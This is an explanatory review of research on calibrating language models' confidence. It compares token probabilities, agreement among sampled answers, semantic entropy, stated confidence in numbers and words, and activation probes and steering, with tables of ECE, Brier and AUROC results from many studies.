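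In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on five open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The models attempted more than 2,000 mathematics problems from three test sets: GSM8K and SVAMP, on which most models did well, and the harder GSMHard. The researchers computed confidence from the answer tokens alone and from the whole response, including the reasoning, and also computed P(True). The table gives the ECE for three of the models on GSM8K and GSMHard.

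| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE, answer tokens, average | ECE, whole response, average | ECE, whole response, geometric mean | ECE, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.333 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSM8K | 65.0% | 0.304 | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.315 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSMHard | 32.0% | 0.637 | 0.588 | 0.556 | 0.634 |
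| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.183 |

The problem is clearest in Qwen3-8B-Thinking, whose ECE for the answer tokens equals its error rate on both tests (4.2% and 19.0%). This happens when a model gives every answer a confidence of about 1, whether it is right or wrong. The model's low ECE on GSM8K (0.042) therefore reflects its accuracy and does not measure its ability to flag mistakes.

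Averaging token probabilities over the whole response gave a lower ECE than using only the answer tokens, for all five models on all three tests. When Ma and colleagues plotted a running average of the token probabilities, right and wrong responses looked alike at first, since many of them open with similar phrases. The average then tended to rise in responses that ended with the right answer and fall in those that didn't, though no single token revealed the error. On GSMHard, the geometric mean usually did better than the ordinary average, probably because it falls further when a response contains a few very unlikely tokens.

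Even so, these scores barely change with the difficulty of the test. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 82.4% of GSM8K but only 35.0% of GSMHard. Given an ECE of 0.053 on GSM8K, its average confidence over the whole response must have been at least 0.77 there, and the GSMHard figures are consistent with an average of about 0.81. The model may be well calibrated on GSM8K largely because typical token probabilities in such text happen to be close to its accuracy on that test.

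P(True) has the same problem. For DeepSeek-R1-8B on GSMHard, an ECE of 0.634 with 32% accuracy suggests an average P(True) of about 0.95. In 2022, base models given no examples mostly produced values near 0.5, so the score can be too high or too low.

Ma and colleagues got much better calibration on GSMHard by randomly switching off parts of the network and measuring how much the answer tokens' probabilities changed. The ECE for Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0.152. But the method takes about five extra passes through the network, and they had to choose what share to switch off separately for each model and test. All their models are small by 2026 standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to the largest systems.

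### Sampling the answer again

In the multiplication example, the model's uncertainty appears only when its runs are compared. Agreement between the answers measures it if each run generates new reasoning. At temperature 1, the share of runs that end in 408 estimates P(408 | x), the probability of that answer summed over all possible reasoning. The share also combines different wordings of the same answer. If P(408 | x) is 0.7, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.14 with ten samples and 0.06 with 50.

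Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, also groups sampled answers by meaning, but it takes account of every group instead of only the largest. If a share p꜀ of the samples has meaning c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ꜀ p꜀ ln p꜀

Grouping answers by meaning removes the part of the entropy that comes from phrasing. Suppose ten answers to the question about *The Origin of Species* name Darwin seven times, Wallace twice and Huxley once. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If all ten answers were worded differently, a program that compared only the strings would count ten groups and get ln 10 = 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten samples.

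The same samples give different confidence scores depending on how we summarize them. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) compares three scores: the share of the most common answer, its lead over the runner-up, and one minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum for that number of different answers. Here are the three scores for four possible splits of ten samples.

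| Split of ten samples | Share of top answer | Lead over runner-up | Entropy in nats | Confidence from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.50 | 0.16 |

The top answer has the same share in the last two rows, but in one of them a second answer also has a large share. By entropy alone, the even split would rank as less uncertain than the 7, 2, 1 split because it has fewer different answers.

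Lyu and colleagues tested them on 11 models and nine reasoning datasets, drawing 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.4. They compared the results with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, where available. These are average Brier scores (lower is better).

| Model | Share of top answer | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.209 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.252 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.183 | 0.324 |
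| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.202 | 0.514 |
| OLMo-7B, instruction-tuned and preference-aligned | 0.268 | 0.523 |

Giving every answer a score of 0.5 would produce a Brier score of 0.25, so token probability did worse than that constant for every open model in the study. Agreement beat it easily in most cases, but not for the last OLMo model. For Codex, P(True) with eight examples came in between, at 0.179. Agreement helped a lot with only three to five samples, and the scores usually stopped improving after 15 to 20. All of these models are now several generations old.

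### When agreement is calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and used the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, whether in a word or a full sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, unlike in the 2022 multiple-choice tests. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, mostly through overconfidence.

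Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result by extending the argument about log loss. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a total probability of 70% on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would reduce the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss. They then assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. To make one from the first token onward, the network must be able to predict, before it has written anything, which answers it is likely to give.

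That is plausible for the capital of France but not for a long calculation, whose result depends on steps the model hasn't written yet. The theory therefore predicts that reasoning can break calibration, and it did in mathematics. Base models were calibrated on math problems when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only modestly more common than the others. To test the theory further, the researchers trained small additions to five base models to predict the distribution of final answers from the question alone. The better the prediction, the better calibrated the agreement among the model's answers tended to be.

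Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, report that written explanations improved calibration in large models. The two results are compatible because Lyu and colleagues relied mainly on the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy. A model that is always right with 0.7 agreement among its samples is underconfident by 0.3, but its Brier score is 0.09. A perfectly calibrated model with 0.6 confidence in every answer gets a worse score, 0.24. Lyu and colleagues also used a lower temperature, which makes samples agree more and may have reduced underconfidence.

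### Errors that agreement misses

A model's answers to the same question can vary even when the model isn't uncertain. Kadavath and colleagues drew 200 answers per question and measured their entropy without grouping them by meaning. Low entropy was associated with correct answers on trivia, but on programming tasks entropy became a worse signal of correctness as models grew. Larger models solved more of the problems and often wrote several different programs that all worked. Grouping by meaning would help here only if the method could identify programs that do the same job. Entropy can also be high when a question has more than one correct answer, as with the capital of Georgia, which could be Tbilisi or Atlanta.

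Measuring agreement between samples fails more seriously when the model repeats an error. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so checking agreement would have exposed the guess. But if a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, all ten samples may name Sydney. Agreement is then 1 and semantic entropy is 0, the same as when the model consistently gives a correct answer. If the model writes "Sydney" with a probability of 0.95, drawing a thousand samples only gives a more precise estimate of that probability.

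Some models make unanimous errors more often than others. If agreement is calibrated, as Nakkiran and colleagues found for base models giving direct answers, these errors must be rare across the whole set of questions, though they can still cluster in one subject. Overconfident assistants, which are the models most people use, make them more often.

### Who can read the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) can read the probability of every token. Users of a closed model can read only what the company's interface returns. Lyu and colleagues couldn't get the token probabilities they needed from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, so for those two models they compared agreement only with stated confidence. Ma and colleagues restricted their 2026 study to open-weight models, where they could read the probabilities and switch off parts of the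 network. P(True) also requires access to token probabilities, because it is the probability of a token. Measuring agreement requires only the text, so a user of a closed model can still estimate how likely the model is to give an answer by paying to run the question many times.

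## Can the confidence that a model states be trusted?

Users can ask a model how sure it is, and the reply is usually the only confidence score they see. This stated confidence often carries some information about whether an answer is right, but it tends to be too high on hard questions and can change considerably with the wording of the request.

### Ways to ask for a confidence score

Researchers can ask a model for an answer and a probability together, and get a reply such as "Charles Darwin, 95%". They can also ask for the answer alone, then ask for the probability in a later turn or a separate conversation. Some ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each, such as Darwin 80%, Wallace 15% and Huxley 5%. Others ask for words such as "almost certain" or "likely", which they then convert into numbers.

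*Just Ask for Calibration* compared these methods on five assistants from 2023, using trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and TruthfulQA. Most of the assistants didn't provide token probabilities, so the researchers asked each question ten times and used the share of answers that matched the most common one. Their main finding is that stated confidence often has half the calibration error of a model's own probabilities, but they estimated those probabilities from answer agreement. These are the ECE values for GPT-4.

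| Source of the confidence score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.315 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

(The researchers' definition of ECE mentions squaring the gap in each bin, so these values are best compared only with one another.)

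On SciQ, asking for a single guess barely improved on agreement, but asking for four cut the error by about three-quarters, probably because a model that has just listed three alternatives to its top answer has to leave some probability for them. Asking for the probability in a second turn didn't help, and when GPT-3.5 gave one guess, doing so raised its ECE on all three tests.

The researchers also measured how accurate each assistant would be if it kept only its most confident answers. That accuracy depends on how the scores rank the answers, not on their scale. On TriviaQA and SciQ, GPT-4's stated confidence and the agreement among its ten samples did about equally well, so the advantage of stated confidence there was mostly better calibration. Stated confidence did clearly better on TruthfulQA, where a model may repeat the same popular misconception in all ten samples.

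Asking a model to rate something other than its confidence can also change how well calibrated it appears. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared models' accuracy with estimates of success based on their ratings of confidence, ability and effort. On the standard tasks, the GPT model tested was overconfident by 0.108 based on its confidence ratings and by 0.004 based on its ability ratings. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the figures were 0.370 and 0.194. The Claude model was underconfident on all three ratings.

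### Is stated confidence only an imitation?

Vandeventer and colleagues object that a stated confidence is just more generated text. It can still be informative if the number rises and falls with the model's own chance of being right. A model that only copied how people express confidence would fail this test on tasks where its strengths differ from people's.

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. GPT-3 was a good subject because it beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse at arithmetic such as 2 × 3 × 7. The researchers sorted the questions into types and measured how often GPT-3 was right on each. If it was right on 30% of the questions of one type, the training examples gave every answer of that type a confidence of 30%. They kept GPT-3's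 original answers, so the training changed only the stated confidence.

The training set had about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples. One test set used multiplication and division, and the other had questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Source of the confidence score | Several correct answers | Multiplication and division |
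|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same number for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

On the questions with several correct answers, stated confidence did much better than the alternatives. GPT-3 found these questions easier, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21% on the training questions. It raised its confidence, but not by enough. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did no better than giving every answer the same confidence. Lin and colleagues found that 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as the full training, which suggests that GPT-3 already had much of the relevant information and mainly had to learn how to express it.

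The experiment shows that training can tie the stated probability to a model's own ability, but assistants may lack this link without such training. Kim and Kang tested five open assistants with 7 to 9 billion weights by filling in an answer and letting the model write only the probability. Answers that belonged to a different question got an average of 0.18, so the probability did depend on the answer. But a correct answer got, on average, only 0.056 more than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The wrong answer got a higher probability in 22% of these pairs and the same probability in 46%.

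An answer's spelling affected the models' stated confidence more than its truth did. On TriviaQA, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the dataset's standard form raised stated confidence by 0.114. The models also stated 0.044 more confidence in their own wrong answers than in another model's wrong answers to the same questions. For these small models, stated confidence works well for catching absurd answers but poorly for catching plausible mistakes.

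### Early assistants gave high numbers to almost everything

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked five models to answer eight sets of questions, from arithmetic to law, and to state their confidence in each answer. Most of the stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. People express confidence in much the same way, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models may have been imitating them. The table gives averages over the eight sets.

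| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

Stronger models did better on both measures, but even GPT-4's confidence was only a modest guide to which answers were wrong.

Xiong and colleagues tried several prompts to reduce overconfidence. With one, they had the model state its confidence in each step of its reasoning, then multiplied those confidences. Eight steps at 95% each give 0.95⁸ = 0.66, well below the numbers the models usually gave. But multiplication lowers the confidence of right and wrong answers alike, so it can reduce ECE without making errors easier to find. In general, the prompts improved calibration much more than discrimination.

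Better accuracy can also make a useless confidence score look calibrated. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, it was right 93.6% of the time and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.064, but its AUROC would be 0.5, because identical scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Overconfidence depends on difficulty

Psychologists have long known that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same hard-easy effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across all question sets, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test, which were hard for them, and mostly underconfident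 on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy.

Those tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed one that varies difficulty alone. LifeEval gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability:

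P(guess − r ≤ age at death ≤ guess + r | sex, age already reached)

where r is the allowed error in years. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Between these two averages, the true probability rose by 82.4 percentage points and stated confidence by only 46.3. Confidence that moves too little will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even if it is about right on average.

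The five reasoning models did much better than the six others, which the study calls chat models.

| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of the guess | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The best possible guesses would have averaged 56.8%, so both groups guessed well. The chat models' main weakness was judging how likely their guesses were to succeed. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose almost one point for every point the best possible score fell, so its stated confidence barely changed with difficulty. The reasoning models also rounded less, giving multiples of 5% in 61% of their replies, compared with 91% for the chat models.

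LifeEval is a limited test of self-knowledge. Its uncertainty comes from human lifespans, so a model could state the right probability by recalling life tables, which may have been in its training data. That would not show that the model can detect its own errors in recalling facts or doing calculations.

### Tests of 2026 models

Developers rarely publish calibration figures, so most of the evidence on recent models comes from small independent tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 200 multiple-choice questions, which the researchers keep private so models can't train on them. Some are spatial puzzles or calculations. Others ask for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something the model can't know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

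With four options, a model that guesses at random and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores of the 15 models, both 0.103. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort.

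A volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, so the researchers conclude that the best models can match or exceed the human baseline. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Someone who gives every answer a confidence equal to their accuracy, a, has a Brier score of a(1 − a). Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so a constant confidence would have given it a score of 0.143, and its stated confidences improved on that by 28%. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, which gives a constant-confidence score of 0.208, and improved on that by about half. The volunteer's results by category average 66%, not 70.5%, but the constant-confidence score is above 0.2 either way. The volunteer was less accurate than Gemini but better at judging which answers were wrong, although one person is a weak baseline.

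Good results on one test don't guarantee good results on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on reading values from images of charts and tables. Each model gave 102 answers, based on 34 underlying questions.

| Model | Right | Average stated confidence | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% | −7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% | +0.8 |
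| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% | −6.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% | −1.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% | −5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% | +13.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models on *ConfidenceBench*, was badly overconfident on this easy test, while four of the others were underconfident, as the hard-easy effect predicts. In a harder test, the models had to find facts in a folder of financial documents. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. His audit of that test's automatic grader found that several of his conclusions depended on the grader.

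A model's average confidence can also match its accuracy even if its confidence is not much lower when it is wrong. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), models judged whether portraits were real and stated their confidence. Most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, had an average confidence of 87.5% and an accuracy of 58.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, had an average confidence within 0.1 points of its accuracy. But even in the best July model, average confidence was only 12.4 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

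The opposite can happen on very hard problems, where the stated probabilities are far too high but their order is still useful. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a test in which one model gave its probability of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and solved nine of them.

| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
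|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 |

The model's average stated probability was 0.617, but its success rate was 0.103. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 0.5. The stated probabilities still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. A mathematician who checked only the 26 problems with a stated probability of at least 0.7 would have found six of the nine solutions. With so few solutions, the ranking could easily look different on another set of conjectures. The model typically erred by treating a plausible simplification of a problem as a complete proof.

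### The same answers can favor either signal

Researchers often test whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated. Kim and Kang found that the result can depend on where the token probability is measured. They asked each of five models for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then changed only the text in front of the answer when computing its token probability, keeping the same answer, stated confidence and verdict on whether the answer was right.

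In one version, the model's reply to the plain question was the answer alone. In another, the reply began with "Answer:". In the last, the answer followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a guess and a probability. The figures are averages over 20 combinations of a model and a question set.

| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
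| Token score, plain question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score, reply begins with "Answer:" | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token score, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than the token score measured after the plain question, but a lower one than the token score measured after the original prompt. Switching between these two token scores changed which signal was better in 13 of the 20 combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in 8 of those.

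The average ECE of the token score hardly changed, despite large shifts in opposite directions. The average token score was 0.149 after the plain question, usually below the models' accuracy, and 0.732 after the original prompt, always above it. Which score is closer to the accuracy depends on how hard the questions are. For a hypothetical model with an average stated confidence of 0.85 and average token scores of 0.15 and 0.73, the table gives the distance of each from the model's accuracy.

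| Accuracy | Stated confidence | Token score, plain question | Token score, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.13 |

At 60% accuracy, stated confidence looks better than token probability in one version and worse in the other, although the answers are the same. At 30% accuracy, token probability looks better in both versions.

Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Adding it to the version with "Answer:" raised the AUROC of the token score from 0.549 to 0.722, while asking for a probability hardly affected the ranking. The instruction probably helps because, after a plain question, the model splits probability between a bare "Charles Darwin" and other wordings of the same answer. The instruction rules out most of those other wordings, so the score reflects doubt about the answer itself.

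The comparison also depends on how answers are marked. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer that contained the correct one or was contained in it, so "Darwin" would count for "Charles Darwin". Requiring an exact match lowered the measured accuracy, bringing it closer to the low token scores from the plain question and further from the high stated confidence. This moved the ECE comparison by 0.181 in favor of token probability. With the original prompt, both scores were already too high, and the comparison moved by only 0.005.

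The effect of the prompt was at least as large in models with up to 72 billion weights. It was small for four of the five main models when they chose from lettered options, which leave little choice of wording. The study didn't cover closed models or answers that follow written reasoning.

### Why earlier studies disagree

*Just Ask for Calibration* favored stated confidence over the share of repeated samples that agree, while Xiong and colleagues favored agreement. Much of the conflict disappears when the prompts, measures and questions are similar. Xiong and colleagues gave these averages for GPT-3.5 on five question sets.

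| Source of the confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One stated number, after reasoning | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| Several guesses with probabilities | 0.178 | 0.652 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.187 | 0.730 |

Agreement easily beats a single stated number. But when the model lists several guesses, as in the most successful prompts of *Just Ask for Calibration*, stated confidence has a slightly lower ECE than agreement. Agreement still has the better AUROC, mostly because of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, where its AUROC was 0.927. Without GSM8K, the average AUROC is 0.681 for agreement and 0.669 for several guesses. *Just Ask for Calibration* had no arithmetic questions, so it didn't cover the kind of task where agreement had its largest advantage.

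Combining the two signals can improve calibration. Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-4 for several guesses, repeated the question five times and fitted probabilities to the way the model ranked its guesses. This reduced the average ECE from 0.120 for agreement alone to 0.069, though AUROC rose only from 0.669 to 0.676.

Other comparisons differ in the choices that Kim and Kang tested. They reviewed 15 methods from 12 published studies that compared stated confidence with a score based on probabilities or repeated samples. Six methods took that score from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and five from a prompt that did. For the other four, the prompt had to be inferred from the papers' descriptions. A claim that one signal is better calibrated therefore means little without the full prompt, the marking rule and the kind of question.

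### What a model means by "likely"

Models often express confidence in words. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that people tend to act on an answer that sounds confident and check one that sounds hesitant. Testing the calibration of a word such as "likely" requires first turning it into a number, either by asking people what probability the word suggests to them or by counting how often the model is right when it uses the word.

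*Just Ask for Calibration* tried both. The researchers had the assistants choose from a fixed list of phrases that ran from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They converted the phrases to probabilities first with a social media survey of 123 people, then with each assistant's measured accuracy on a separate set of questions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for each.

| Assistant | SciQ, survey | SciQ, measured | TruthfulQA, survey | TruthfulQA, measured |
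|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.166 | 0.064 | 0.306 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4 | 0.148 | 0.028 | 0.241 | 0.082 |
| Claude 2 | 0.238 | 0.049 | 0.381 | 0.099 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.071 | 0.019 | 0.376 | 0.047 |

Defining each phrase by its measured accuracy, instead of by the survey, reduced the calibration error in every case, so people's understanding of a phrase often didn't match how often the assistant was right when using it. For GPT-4, the survey meanings worked well on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.051, but poorly on TruthfulQA. A reader who learned from trivia questions how far to trust GPT-4's "likely" would have been misled on questions about popular misconceptions. The meanings based on measured accuracy didn't help identify wrong answers, however, because the assistant still used the same phrases for the same answers.

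The ordinary meanings of words can even be a hindrance. When Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence with labels instead of numbers, meaningless names worked slightly better than words such as "low" and "medium".

Whether models express confidence better in words or in numbers seems to depend on the model and the test. *Just Ask for Calibration* found numbers at least as good as words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found words better for one model. In situations where it should have been uncertain, the model expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words and in 80% when it used a numerical scale. On that scale, it chose 5, the highest rating, almost regardless of the situation.

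## Does a model have an internal signal of whether it is right?

The numbers a model's network computes may carry information about which of its answers are wrong, even if the model states 95% confidence in nearly every answer. Researchers look for this information with simple classifiers and alter the numbers to see whether the model's behavior changes.

### Reading correctness from activations

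Activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute for each token. A model with several billion weights has a few thousand of them per token in each layer. A linear probe takes one token's activations from one layer, h, and estimates the probability that the model's answer is right:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w · h means multiplying each activation by its own weight and adding up the results. To train a probe, researchers have the model answer many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and adjust w and b until the probe's estimates fit the marks. The model itself stays the same. Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights 0.8 and 0.5, and b is −0.3. The sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69.

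In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 4B, a small assistant, using its answers to 2,000 trivia questions. On 1,000 new questions, the assistant was right 57.2% of the time but stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers. The table compares how well different signals separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
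| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| Probe on the first layer | 0.619 |
| Entropy of the first token's probabilities | 0.701 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.805 |
| Probe on the middle layer | 0.837 |

The probes in the table read the activations at the last token of the answer. These results come from one small model in a single-author preprint, but the gap between 0.554 and 0.837 is large.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness and that a weighted sum can extract it, but not that the model uses this information. The probe also learns from labels of right and wrong answers that the model never sees, and it may pick up something that only correlates with errors. If a model is bad at questions about opera, a probe that detects opera will predict some of its mistakes. To find out whether the model uses a signal, researchers have to change the activations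 and see what happens to the output.

### The confidence-faithfulness gap

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the signal for accuracy with the signal for stated confidence. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on questions from MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and measured accuracy on each question by having the model answer it 50 times. They trained one probe to predict this accuracy from the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They trained another to predict the confidence the model stated when a prompt asked only for its confidence. In the Qwen base model, the accuracy probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with measured accuracy.

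A probe's weights define a direction, the one in which its reading rises fastest. The cosine measures how closely two directions, u and v, align:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Miao and Ungar compared the directions of two probes, one for accuracy and one for stated confidence, using the cosine between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so moving the activations along the direction for stated confidence hardly changes the accuracy probe's reading. They conclude that the models contain a good estimate of their own accuracy but fail to use it when they state their confidence.

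The angle alone is weaker evidence than it seems. With thousands of dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so we would expect any two unrelated directions to be nearly at right angles. Two readings can also be correlated even if their directions are at right angles, just as height and shoe size are separate axes on a chart but tall people tend to have bigger feet.

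The result also depends on how the directions are measured. When Miao and Ungar instead subtracted the average activations for low cases from the average for high cases, the cosine reached +0.26 if the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, but fell to −0.63 if it also asked for a solution. They attribute the drop to interference from reasoning. However, their prompt asks for the rating first, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem may be enough to cause the drop.

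Their steering experiments are stronger evidence because they change the activations. Miao and Ungar used 11 prompts that pushed a model toward different levels of confidence in the same question. They averaged the difference between its activations when it stated high confidence and when it stated low confidence, then added a multiple of this average to the activations while the model was writing its confidence rating. On MATH, Llama's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% with a multiple of −0.75 and 86% with +0.75. The average difference therefore gives a direction in the activations that controls the number the model writes.

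In the final test, the accuracy probe estimated the chance of a correct answer to each question, and the researchers chose the amount of steering that would make the model's stated confidence match that estimate. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on MATH.

| Model | Stated confidence | After steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
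| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

The paper's summary gives a reduction of four to seven times, which doesn't match its table. The ECE compares averages over 50 ratings and 50 solutions per question, so it hides the variation a user would see between single replies. The improvement relies on a probe that the researchers trained on marked answers, and a program could show users the probe's estimate directly, without steering. The experiment shows that a usable estimate can be extracted from the activations, but it doesn't show that a model would state it unaided.

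### Where the stated number comes from

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might form an estimate while processing its answer and retrieve it later. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, all at Google, tested these possibilities mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break, and a request for a confidence rating that ended in a colon. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, so the activations at the line break can't reflect the request after it.

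The activations at the line break still affected the rating. When the researchers replaced a high-confidence question's activations with those from a low-confidence question, the rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence caused no such shift, so these activations carry information about confidence, not just the content of the answer.

Using a shorter prompt, the researchers then blocked paths that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and counted how often the first token of the rating changed. Blocking the direct path from the question and answer to the final colon changed it about 10% of the time, no more than a control did. Blocking the path from the line break to the colon changed it about 21% of the time, and blocking the path from the answer to the line break about 20%. This suggests that the information passes from the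 answer to the line break and then to the colon. Kumaran and colleagues consider this the main route but not the only one, and they found similar evidence in Qwen2.5-7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

In the same study, probes could predict correctness from the activations at the token just after the line break. Changing those activations had no effect on the rating, so the model doesn't seem to use that information.

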